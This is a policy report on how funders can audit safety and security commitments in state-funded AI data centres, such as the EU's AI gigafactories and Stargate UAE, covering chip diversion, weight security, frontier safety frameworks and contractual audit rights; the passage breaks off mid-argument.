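# Auditing Safety and Security Commitments in State-Funded AI Compute Projects

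## State-funded AI compute projects and who takes part in them

A state-funded compute project is an AI data centre that a government pays for, whether it owns the site, gives a grant, buys computing time or invests through a fund it controls. The parties to such a project make commitments to one another, for example that the chips will stay at the agreed site, that customers from certain countries will get no access, or that developers will test their models for dangerous capabilities. Auditing these commitments means using evidence to find out whether the parties keep them.

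The European Union plans up to seven "AI gigafactories". Private consortia will build and run them, and public bodies will buy computing time on them (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and participating countries pay for supercomputers. None of the gigafactories exists yet. Bids are due by 3 December 2026 for the three larger projects and by 4 February 2027 for the four medium-sized ones (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

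G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is building a campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned electrical capacity of 5 gigawatts, which American companies will help operate, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster named Stargate UAE, and its first 200 megawatts are due in 2026, though in late October it was still unclear how far the work had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

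### Chips, clusters, training runs and weights

In this field, "compute" means computing power. Its basic unit is the AI chip, a data-centre processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Many AI chips descend from graphics processors, so the industry still calls them GPUs. A cluster is a set of these chips, often many thousands, wired together to work as a single machine. Operators mostly keep a cluster in one place because communication over distance causes delays (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

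Developers want the largest clusters for training runs. During a training run, the cluster processes a vast body of data, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, to improve the model's outputs. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model without having paid for the training. Using the finished model to answer requests, called inference, also takes chips.

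Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through computing power because chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which can be copied easily and used by many people at once. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place and kept under guard, and several thousand of them need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. According to The National's figures, the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE would, at full load, use almost three times as much power as all the data centres now in the country combined. The chips also come from few places. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that one manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

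Counting chips, however, does not show what they are used for. A rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model for drug discovery or one for breaking into computer networks. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which seems fair for quantity but not for purpose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify even for their own developers. Sastry and colleagues also concede that some specialised systems do impressive work on far less computing power than the leading models need, so a small cluster is not always harmless.

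EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put the full size of a gigafactory at 75,000 or more "H100-equivalents" for medium-sized projects and 100,000 for larger ones, using an older Nvidia chip, the H100, as the reference unit. The consortia should install the newest hardware they can get. If a newer chip did the work of three H100s, 25,000 of them would meet the lower figure. To check whether a site was as large as its operator claimed, an inspector would need to know the number of chips, the type of each one, and the agreed conversion rate.

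### How a state backs a project

The form of a government's support determines how directly it can access the evidence, and an owner has the most direct access. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) reports that HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company that hopes to install hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips within five years, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and is chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Ownership through such a fund puts a company between the ministry and the machines but leaves the state in control. G42 is harder to classify. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

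With a grant, the government pays part of the cost of a data centre and the recipient owns it. After the government has paid, its control over the project comes mostly from the conditions it wrote into the grant.

Public bodies will support the EU's AI gigafactories by committing to buy computing time for years ahead, which makes it easier for consortia to raise private money. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the maximum EU contribution as €100 million for each medium-sized project and €200 million for each larger one in the first phase, then a further €400 million and €800 million in the second. Across seven projects, that makes €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. National governments must at least match these sums, and the Commission expects private investors to add at least €20 billion.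 According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), only about the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, because the rest depends on the Union's next long-term budget. The EU is therefore a customer that provides a minority of the funding and has a claim on part of the computing time.

A favourable chip licence is permission to export, granted at no cost to the treasury by the supplier state, the country whose law governs the chips. At present that is mainly the United States. A licence alone does not make a project state-funded, but the Gulf projects could hardly go ahead at their planned size without one. Chavez describes a preliminary agreement, as reported in the press in 2025, under which up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year might go to the UAE, with conditions attached. Of these, 100,000 would be for G42's own systems and 400,000 for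 American companies with data centres there. The EU also relies on American suppliers. The Brussels Times reports that, after a trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactory consortia.

### The chain of parties

Besides the supplier state, four other parties matter. The funder is the public body whose money or purchase contract supports the project. The host state is the country on whose territory the data centre stands. The operator runs the data centre, and the tenant is the developer or other customer that uses the computing power. For three projects, going by EuroHPC JU, Reuters and Chavez, the roles fall out roughly like this:

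| Role | EU gigafactory | Stargate UAE | HUMAIN's Nvidia sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | EuroHPC JU and national governments, as buyers | The UAE, through G42 | Saudi Arabia, through its sovereign fund |
| Host state | One or more EU member states | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
| Supplier state | Mainly the United States | United States | United States |
| Operator | A "hosting entity" that the consortium names | G42 for the building; American companies for the AI systems | HUMAIN |
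| Tenant | Public users, companies, and cloud providers with customers of their own | American cloud companies and approved providers | Saudi government, industry and universities |

The boundaries are sometimes less clear. According to Chavez, Microsoft runs its own cloud in some of G42's data centres, inside buildings that G42 owns. An auditor there would probably have to get building entry records from G42 and login records from Microsoft.

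Because different parties hold these roles, one of them can promise something that only another can deliver. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement of 2025 the UAE committed itself to preventing diversion, which means the movement of chips to a place, owner or use that nobody authorised. It also agreed to work with the United States on checks of customers' identity. The two governments reserved the computing power for American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, and for approved cloud providers. But those companies have customers too. In the diagram below, each link rests on the one before it:

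> End user gives its true identity → tenant (a cloud company) checks it → operator admits only approved users → host state keeps its promise to the supplier state

A false name at the left-hand end can lead to a breach of the promise at the right-hand end, even if G42 and the Emirati government have done everything they agreed to do.

The gigafactories have the same problem. A consortium may sell blocks of capacity to large commercial customers, including American cloud companies, which resell it. EuroHPC JU allows these companies "operational autonomy" over their blocks and may exempt them from the tender's conditions on European control, but the duty to screen end users covers the entire facility "without exception". The operator is therefore responsible for screening people with whom it may have no contract. Unless the reseller gives the operator access to its customer records, the operator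 can only pass on what the reseller tells it.

### Commitment, disclosure, verification, audit

A safety commitment is a promise about the models that a developer trains or runs at the site, such as testing them for dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents. A security commitment is a promise to protect chips, facilities and model weights from theft, diversion or unauthorised use. The UAE's promises about diversion and customer checks are security commitments, and they don't address what the models may be able to do. The European promises mix the two. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, AI from the gigafactories will follow EU standards on "data protection, safety, security and ethics", which covers nearly everything and is too broad to check as it stands.

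Suppose that a firm says all 10,000 of its chips are on site. This is a claim, and it becomes a commitment if the firm undertakes to keep them there. The firm then gives the funder an inventory with serial numbers. This is disclosure, which is information that a party gives about itself, true or not. Next, the firm lets an outsider into the halls to compare the serial numbers on the machines with those on the list. This is verification, which is the checking of a claim against evidence that the claimant does not wholly control. The exercise is an audit if the outsider works to criteria that both sides fixed beforehand, such as how many mismatches count as a failure, and ends with a finding.

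A dishonest firm could get around disclosure with a false spreadsheet, but to get around the count it would need to have real chips, or very good imitations, in the racks on the right day. Even an accurate count doesn't detect remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without ever taking possession of them. All 10,000 chips could be in their racks while a barred customer trained a model on them from another continent.

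The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification more loosely, as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party". This definition leaves out what the attesting party has seen, which is what matters between parties that distrust each other. The Board does insist that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight. In the best-known arrangement in the Gulf, Microsoft and G42 signed a 2024 assurance agreement on export rules and security standards, and a joint committee of the two companies reviews their compliance, as Chavez describes. The committee may well catch mistakes, but by the Board's standard the arrangement falls short of an audit because the companies are reviewing themselves.

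### Who is checking whom

A project is easiest to audit when it is in the funder's own territory. A gigafactory will be in an EU member state, under EU law, and its operator will have a contract with the public buyer. If the operator turns an inspector away, the buyer can go to court or dispute the bill. The funder may still be reluctant to audit, because a government that has announced a gigafactory wants it to open, and a bad finding would embarrass the government as well as the operator. Some funders will also be buying time on machines outside their own territory, since eighteen member states have signed the purchase agreement and some of them will use a gigafactory in another member state.

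Checking a project is harder for a state when the project is in another country. American law does not entitle American officials to enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi. They need Emirati consent, either in an agreement between the governments or as a condition of the chip licence, and their main leverage is the ability to withhold the next shipment of chips. According to Reuters' sources, the UAE began to rethink its single 5-gigawatt campus after Iranian attacks damaged data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and will now probably spread most of it over a network of sites, some of them perhaps underground. G42 told Reuters that work was going ahead as planned. Inspectors would need permission for each additional site, and keeping locations secret, though a sensible defence against missiles, would make it harder to establish how many sites there are.

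In a state-directed project, a government sets the aims and workloads, no matter who owns the building. These projects are the hardest to audit because the government being audited is also the authority that would normally send the auditors, and it can often invoke defence or official secrecy.

A project that starts in either of the easier positions can end up in this one. Reuters reports that Emirati officials are considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. EuroHPC JU wants the gigafactories to be able to do work with both civilian and military uses, although it does not require them to handle classified information. It also allows an entity that represents a member state to lead a consortium, so the same government could sell, buy and use the computing time.

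## What makes a safety commitment checkable

An auditor can have the run of a data centre and still have nothing to report if nobody has said what would count as a broken promise. Before an audit can begin, the text of a commitment has to settle five things:

1. a named party, which owes the promise and is able to keep it;
2. a measurable condition, meaning one that two people with the same evidence would judge alike;
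3. a date by which the party must meet the condition, or a period over which it must go on meeting it;
4. the evidence that would show a breach, and who has to produce it;
5. a stated consequence if an auditor finds a breach.

Suppose the firm with 10,000 chips promises to "keep its chips secure". No inspection could show that the firm had broken this promise, because almost any finding would be compatible with it. The firm could promise instead that every chip on a list of serial numbers will stay in one building until the end of 2029, and that an inspector may compare the list with the racks twice a year. It could add that a missing chip counts as a breach unless the firm reported the removal within a week, and that a breach will delay its next delivery. An inspector could then establish a breach by finding one empty slot with no report.

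The consequence of a breach is a slightly odd item on the list, since an auditor can count chips without knowing the penalty. It belongs there because people easily ignore a finding that triggers no penalty, and because the parties have to decide beforehand how much a small breach matters.

### Kinds of commitment

Most commitments in this field promise to protect weights, keep chips in place, limit users, test models or report incidents. The table gives a real example of each. The first comes from the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reprints their wording. The next two are the Emirati promise about diversion and the European rule about customers. The last two come from G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

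| Kind | Example | What an auditor could examine | What the public text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Only staff whose jobs require it may reach the weights | Access lists, login records | Who decides which jobs require it |
| Keeping chips in place | The UAE will prevent diversion | Serial numbers in the racks | How many missing chips make a breach |
| Limiting users | A gigafactory must screen every end user | Customer records, refused applications | How the operator sees past a reseller |
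| Testing models | G42 requires automated and manual "red-teaming", which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses | Dated test reports | Which result should stop a release |
| Reporting incidents | G42 is setting up procedures for prompt reporting | Time between an incident and the report | What counts as an incident, and as prompt |

Chips are the easiest of these to check because an auditor can see whether each one is in its rack. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an auditor can only look for signs of access. Incident reports are hard to check because a well-run site and a secretive one may both send in nothing. A funder can address this by asking for a signed statement every month, even when nothing has happened. A company that hides an incident then has to sign a false statement, and an auditor who later finds the incident in the system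 logs has proof of a breach.

### Rewriting a European pledge

The German broadcaster DW describes the pledge that gigafactory AI will follow EU standards on "data protection, safety, security and ethics" as one of the Commission's attempts to calm public worries about the technology. As worded on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the pledge has none of the five properties. Its subject is "AI technologies", so it binds no particular company or agency. "Standards" might mean laws, technical norms or general principles. One reporter guessed that the Commission had the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in mind, in an article republished by the Canadian privacy association FIPA, *EU lays out 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. Those laws deal with online platforms and the market power of large technology companies, and have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.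 The EU's AI Act would be a better guess, but the pledge's wording doesn't settle the question.

An inspector could check a promise that a gigafactory will have "at least as many processors as the most powerful AI factory" by counting the processors in both places, and a consortium with too few would fail. AI factories are smaller EU computing centres that support start-ups and other small companies, and EuroHPC JU oversees 19 of them. But a consortium could meet the promise with slow chips, and the requirement would change whenever an AI factory bought more processors. The tender's own measure, a fixed number of H100-equivalents, avoids both problems. Neither version addresses safety, and it is much easier to write a checkable promise about the size of a machine than about what people do with it.

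Still, the pledge on standards could be rewritten so that somebody could break it. Here is one attempt, with invented numbers:

> From the first day of service until the public purchase contract ends, the consortium will let a tenant use more than 10,000 H100-equivalents for a training run only if the tenant has given the EU's AI Office a safety framework that covers the model. The consortium will keep the AI Office's receipt for each such run and show it to an auditor within ten working days. If a run has no receipt, the consortium is in breach and the public buyers may withhold a quarter's payment.

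The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, and a safety framework is a company's written policy for handling severe risks. An auditor could take the list of large runs, ask for the receipts and find one missing. But the rewritten pledge covers much less than the original and omits data protection and ethics. A tenant could also keep its work off the list by splitting it into runs of 9,000 H100-equivalents, and a receipt shows that a framework exists but not that anyone follows it. Drafters have to decide which part of a broad promise matters most, and then write several narrow commitments.

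### How companies kept their White House commitments

The best evidence on what happens to loosely worded promises comes from the White House commitments. The Biden administration obtained these eight commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

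The two scorers used the same rubric to judge whether a company had shown that it did what it promised. Their initial scores matched in 363 cases, or about three in four. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to the wording of the commitments. One commitment, for example, was to protect children. Meta earned the point by working with child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

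The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. The averages for each commitment differed even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
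| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The score for watermarking, which means marking pictures and sound so that others can tell an AI made them, overstates how well the companies did. Half of them had no models that produce pictures or sound, and they could get full marks because they had nothing to mark. The eight companies that had such models averaged 84%. The problem arose because the same commitment applied to companies in different lines of business. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name the companies or the layer of the supply chain they apply to.

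Weight security ranked last, but Wang and colleagues give two different averages for it. Their introduction reports 17% and lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, among eleven companies that scored zero. Their detailed scores give Palantir full marks, and that change alone raises the average to 23%. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing that earned a point. Microsoft, whose cloud runs in some of G42's buildings, scored two out of three because the researchers found material on secure storage and restricted access but none on insider threats.

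The study measured disclosure, so all these scores depend on what companies chose to publish. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate document. The company may have had a good insider-threat programme but not disclosed it, perhaps for sensible security reasons, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A point does not prove much either, because it rests on the company's own account. Salesforce said it rewarded outsiders who find flaws, but it got no point because it had not said that the scheme covered its AI systems. Another company could have earned the point by adding one sentence to its website. A funder can check more than these researchers could, because it can ask for internal records before it pays.

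### Security levels for model weights

The White House text asked companies to keep weights in "an appropriately secure environment". What is appropriate depends on who is trying to get in. RAND, an American research institute, built a scale on this idea. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out five security levels and defined each by the attackers that it should stop:

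- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professional hackers who make an opportunistic attempt;
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
- SL4: standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, such as state intelligence services;
- SL5: operations to which the most capable of those organisations give top priority.

A promise to reach SL3 is fairly clear but hard for an auditor to check. Auditors usually go through a list of controls, such as encrypted storage, a rule that two people must approve access, and a log of every copy. A site can pass every item and still lose its weights to someone who bribes the right engineer or finds a flaw that isn't on the list. Auditors can also hire specialists to attack the site. The site fails if they get the weights, but if they don't, the auditor learns only that this team could not do it with this budget in these few weeks. That result is useful,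 but it doesn't show that the site could withstand an intelligence service willing to work for years to steal the weights.

When a data centre is abroad, the supplier state may also see the host state as a potential attacker, one that could act through the local police, courts and power company. A good commitment would therefore both list the controls and require a yearly test attack by outsiders, with the budget, permitted targets and duration fixed beforehand. The operator should not be able to claim SL4 based on the list alone.

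### The Seoul commitments and G42's framework

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" means the most advanced models). They agreed to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve companies had done so by December 2025, including G42 but not the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi that also signed in Seoul.

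It is harder to say what the twelve documents oblige anyone to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, many of the measures in them are voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, so better documents are possible. The scores cover only what companies have written, and their conduct could be better or worse.

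Two of these weaknesses matter most to an auditor. First, most companies write that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause in development, or will take them "as appropriate", and they often don't make clear who decides. Second, every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to make if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a measurable level of danger, the safeguards must reach a measurable level of strength, and if they can't, the company stops. An auditor could check such a commitment by comparing the test results with the safeguards.

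G42 published its framework in February 2025. The framework covers the company's own models, while a separate compliance system covers the chips it gets under American export licences. In its summary, G42 sets thresholds for two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describes four levels of safeguards on how people use a model and four levels of security for its weights. G42 also promises annual transparency reports, which an outsider can check more easily than the other commitments. The first report came out in October 2025, so the next is due in October 2026.

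The timetable is also hard to check. G42 gave itself six months to set up its "governance structures". Eight months after publication, it reported that its top council for responsible AI had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the council had not yet done much. Whether G42 was late depends on whether the council is one of the structures it meant, which the summary of the timetable doesn't make clear.

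An auditor would need access to G42's internal systems to check the security clauses. With that access, the auditor could look for each of the third level's requirements for protecting the weights: encryption, access controls that involve several people, and a "zero-trust" design, in which users and machines must keep proving their identity even inside the network. The summary describes the fourth level only as "Maximum security measures", which seems too vague for anyone to fail. RAND defines its levels by the attackers they should stop, but the summary describes its levels mainly by their controls, so even if G42 passed every check, a funder would not know which attackers the weights were safe from.

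The threshold for biological weapons is only partly checkable. As quoted by METR, it covers a model that could help "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop such a weapon. This describes the user well, but an auditor would also need to know how much help is too much and which test to use. Precise figures are not always more useful. An auditor could quickly confirm G42's report that 92% of its full-time employees have completed basic training on AI risks, but would learn nothing about the models by doing so.

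In its February 2025 press release, G42 said it would carry out internal audits and "engage in annual external reviews". In the October report this became "annual external governance audits", which is a stronger promise but still in the future tense. Neither passage names an auditor, sets criteria or commits G42 to publishing the result. If "annual" runs from the framework's publication, the first review was due by February 2026, and a government that deals with G42 could ask to see it. Neither SaferAI, the organisation behind the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, nor METR would be an ideal reviewer, because both helped G42 write the framework.

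An auditor would also want to know whom to hold responsible. The February press release put four company officers in charge of a Frontier AI Governance Board. The October report assigns the same duties to a committee, which appears under two different names. The company's rules on exceptions are more helpful. A manager who expects to depart from the responsible AI policy must get approval in advance, and someone must be responsible for restoring compliance when a temporary exception ends. If G42 keeps a record of each exception, an auditor can tell a permitted departure from a breach.

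### The case for vague commitments

A decent argument for starting with vague promises is that negotiators who would argue for years over a number can often agree on a general principle quickly. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers, and a badly chosen number in a contract could do more harm than no number. Microsoft, in the framework that METR quotes, similarly prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, and that companies can apply these measures across countries with different legal systems.

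General promises can also become more specific or more binding over time. The Seoul signatories only had to publish frameworks of some kind. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act are now expected to set measurable risk tiers. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

A vague commitment sets no baseline. If a company never said how much risk it would accept, nobody can show that it now accepts more. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear explanation, which readers can detect only if the earlier text was specific. They also found that several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors' risk, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any company breaking its commitment.

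Making a safety framework legally enforceable doesn't by itself make its commitments checkable, and may encourage developers to write vaguer ones. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state can more easily show that a company broke a precise commitment than one qualified by "as appropriate". The law therefore rewards vague drafting unless it also requires a minimum of precision, as the Code of Practice does for risk tiers.

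Vagueness is therefore easier to justify at a summit than in a contract. A funder about to buy years of computing time can ask for specific promises in return, and it will have less bargaining power once it has signed. If the parties can't yet agree on a test, they can set a deadline for agreeing on one and bar tenants from starting training runs above a certain size until then. On the day the deadline passes, an auditor could check whether the parties have agreed on a test and whether any tenant has started a run above the limit.

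## Audit rights that come with public money

A precise commitment is of little use to a funder that cannot see the evidence. Officials normally have no right to enter a private data centre and ask what is running there. Public money can buy that right, and how much they can see depends on whether the government bought a machine, awarded a grant, signed a lease or paid for computing time.

### What owners, grant-givers, landlords and customers can see

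A public funder can inspect the most when it owns the machine. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation & hardware and software maintenance of "NLAIF" AI-optimised supercomputer* (2026) is a call for a company to supply a Dutch machine that EuroHPC JU will own. An owner can count the chips and require access to the system logs in its contract with the operator. It has no automatic right to open users' models or data, and researchers who use public supercomputers would have good reason to object if it did.

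A grant gives the funder a right to check how its money is spent. *Erasmus+ Programme (ERASMUS+)*, an EU model agreement for education grants, has one article on certificates for accounts and accounting practices and another on checks, reviews, audits and investigations. If a grant for a data centre had similar terms, an auditor could ask for the invoice for every chip and proof that the chips arrived. The auditor could ask what the chips had computed only if the grant set conditions on their use.

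A government that leases out public land can put conditions in the lease. In Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, President Biden told the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal sites for private AI data centres. Companies that leased the sites would have had to meet security standards for their facilities and model weights, and to cooperate with the government in evaluating their most advanced models for national security risks. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, in a new order meant to speed up permits for data centres. The new order still offers federal land but drops the model evaluations. A funder that cares about a condition should get it into a contract early, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order, but a signed lease binds both sides until it ends or they agree to change it.

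A customer has the narrowest audit rights, because it has paid only for a service. It can check that it received the computing hours it ordered, at the agreed speed and price, but it has no right to inspect other customers' work. Large customers can negotiate for broader rights.

| What the public body holds | What an auditor can usually see | What the contract has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Chips, serial numbers, often system logs | Any access to users' models |
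| A grant agreement | Invoices, deliveries, accounts | Records of who used the chips and for what |
| The land | The building and its power supply | Anything about the computing inside |
| An order for computing time | Hours delivered, speed, price | Site security and other customers' use |

### Spending audits and safety audits

Most public audit rights exist to protect public money. Under the EU treaties, the European Court of Auditors may examine records on the premises of anyone who receives payments from the EU budget, so its staff could in principle visit a gigafactory once payments begin. They would check whether the spending was lawful and the financial management sound.

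Suppose the EU buys half the computing time of the firm with 10,000 chips. A spending auditor would compare the firm's invoices with its usage records to see whether it delivered the hours it billed. A safety auditor could use the same records to find the longest jobs, then check whether the firm had screened the customers behind them and whether anyone had tested the resulting models. The firm could pass a spending audit in the same year that a thief copied a tenant's model weights, because the theft would not change any invoices.

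The records used in a spending audit are also useful for checking safety commitments. Delivery notes show which chips arrived, and billing records and electricity bills show when they were heavily used. A funder can also make safety part of the spending audit by making it a condition of payment. If the contract makes each quarter's payment depend on a complete record of user screening, spending auditors have a reason to ask for that record. They would need help from someone who can tell a thorough record from a sloppy one.

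### What the gigafactory regulation provides

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the legal basis for the gigafactories, let EuroHPC JU either own part of a machine or buy computing time on it. Ownership would have meant paying up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and holding that share for at least five years. EuroHPC JU chose to buy computing time, up to the same value and also for at least five years. With the member states' matching money, the public share comes to about a third at most. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* puts the public total for all the sites at up to €10 billion. As a customer, the EU avoids owning chips that will soon be out of date, but it has no automatic right to count them.

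The regulation makes up for some of this by requiring the contract with each consortium to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the Union, to protect its strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. A right to enter the site would fit under that requirement, but the regulation does not spell one out. Its list of required contract terms also omits termination for a breach, so both matters are left to the contract.

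The only yearly audit the regulation requires is much narrower. By 31 January each year, the operator must send EuroHPC JU's Governing Board an audit report and data on the use of the Union's computing time in the previous financial year. The regulation does not say who does the audit. If the Union had bought 17% of a site's time, the report could leave out the other 83%, which might well include the largest training runs. Member states that pay for a gigafactory must agree their own reporting and audit requirements with EuroHPC JU. Those requirements may close some of the gap, but neither they nor the yearly audit expressly covers the time that private customers buy.

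Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body, with members from the Commission and the states that fund the site. The consortium needs this body's approval before it changes the site's ultimate ownership, moves critical assets out of the EU or significantly alters the site's strategic purpose. It also needs approval for access agreements with non-EU entities that might raise concerns about security or the EU's other strategic interests. These requirements give the body advance notice of changes that auditors usually find out about afterwards. However, the regulation doesn't settle who decides whether a customer might raise concerns. If the consortium decides, it can avoid seeking approval by concluding that the customer raises none.

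The voting rules could make the funders slow to act. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board needs at least 75% of all votes to take decisions that concern a governance body, and each state's votes are proportional to what it has committed to the gigafactory in question. A host state that pays most of the national share may therefore be able to block a decision that would embarrass it.

The article on gigafactories has several provisions on security but does not contain the word "safety". One paragraph allows the Union to give free computing time to European projects that develop "open-frontier" models, on condition that the models become widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. It doesn't require anyone to test the models for dangerous capabilities before release. Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, so a funder that wanted a safety check would have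 to require it beforehand.

### What the tender adds

EuroHPC JU's tender, launched on 30 July 2026, goes into more detail on security. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of slides from the month before, outlines the contract that winning consortia will sign. The slides are preliminary and have no legal force, but they contain the clearest commitment on chips. The consortium may use its processors only to build the gigafactory and may not transfer them without the public buyers' agreement. An auditor with a list of serial numbers could check this. If the processors come from the United States, the consortium must also comply with any US restrictions on their use, so the European contract would help enforce US export rules.

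| Subject | What EuroHPC JU requires | What makes it hard to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An EU-controlled company leads the consortium | Control can run through several layers of owners or through loans |
| Records | The site's operating data and logs stay in the EU | Cloud companies with their own blocks of capacity may be exempt |
| Users | The site screens every user, and the governance body monitors how | The governance body may only "suggest" improvements |
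| Site security | The site prevents leaks and unauthorised access at the level of the infrastructure | The minimum requirements name no class of attacker |
| Sensitive work | Extra physical security and compliance with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Someone has to decide which work is sensitive |
| Models | The project complies with the AI Act | The minimum requirements include no separate test of models |

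The rule on records may be the most useful to an auditor. A member state's courts can order an operator to produce logs kept there, and the operator can't refuse on the ground that they are on a server in another jurisdiction. The exemption weakens the rule where an auditor may need it most, because a large cloud company could keep the records of its own block elsewhere.

The scoring of bids gives security a small place. In the first part of the evaluation, a consortium can earn up to 100 points for quality. These are the criteria that bear most directly on security and sovereignty, with their points after weighting:

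| Criterion | Most points it can add |
|---|---|
| Objectives and technical quality, including how the design handles sovereignty and security | 3.2 |
| Quality of service, including security and trustworthiness | 6 |
| Security of the supply chain | 3.2 |
| Value added for the EU, including strategic autonomy | 12 |

The 6 points also cover customer support, so a consortium with an excellent help desk could partly make up for ordinary security. The criteria under that heading don't cover whether developers will test their models for dangerous capabilities, unless the general reference to the AI Act is read to include it. Safety does appear in the tender as a product. The most advanced service the public buyers want includes "AI guardrails for safety and compliance" and tools for auditing compliance with the AI Act. A small company could use these to keep its own chatbot safe and compliant,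 but the funder would learn nothing from them about a tenant that didn't use them.

### When the funder can withhold money

EuroHPC JU has the most power over a consortium just before payments begin. After signing, a consortium has up to 18 months to install at least 25,000 H100-equivalents for a medium-sized project, or 40,000 for a larger one. Payments start only after the site passes a technical audit, and then continue for five years. The audit is meant to confirm that the chips are in place and the site is ready to operate. The auditor could also check access controls during the same visit, but only if the audit criteria included them.

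After that, the pressure drops sharply. According to EuroHPC JU's slides, the consortium may bill at the end of each quarter for services delivered. For a medium-sized project, the EU and the member states together have at least €200 million for the first phase, which is €10 million a quarter if spread evenly over five years. EuroHPC JU estimates the investment in each gigafactory at €4 billion to €5 billion or more, so the owners could probably manage without one quarter's public payment for quite a while if a private tenant was paying well.

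Funders have more leverage in the second phase, because the public contribution could grow by up to €800 million for a medium-sized project and €1.6 billion for a larger one. Expansion depends on the consortium having met its contractual obligations, and EuroHPC JU will carry out another technical audit before it accepts the new equipment. A funder could therefore refuse to expand a project because of its poor safety record, provided that the contract included safety obligations. But the EU has not yet adopted the budget for the second phase, and a consortium may not concede much now for money that might never arrive.

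The framework contract lasts six and a half years, but an operator can run a building for much longer. The audit rights in the contract end when it does, unless the parties agree that some should survive.

### The case for attaching safety conditions

The documents show that public buyers can obtain extensive rights over ownership, data and users, and that the EU has so far asked for little on the safety of models. Whether it should ask for more depends on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

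1. Very large clusters can train models that are able to cause severe harm.
2. A government that pays for such a cluster makes it likelier that the cluster will exist, and so shares responsibility for what people do with it.
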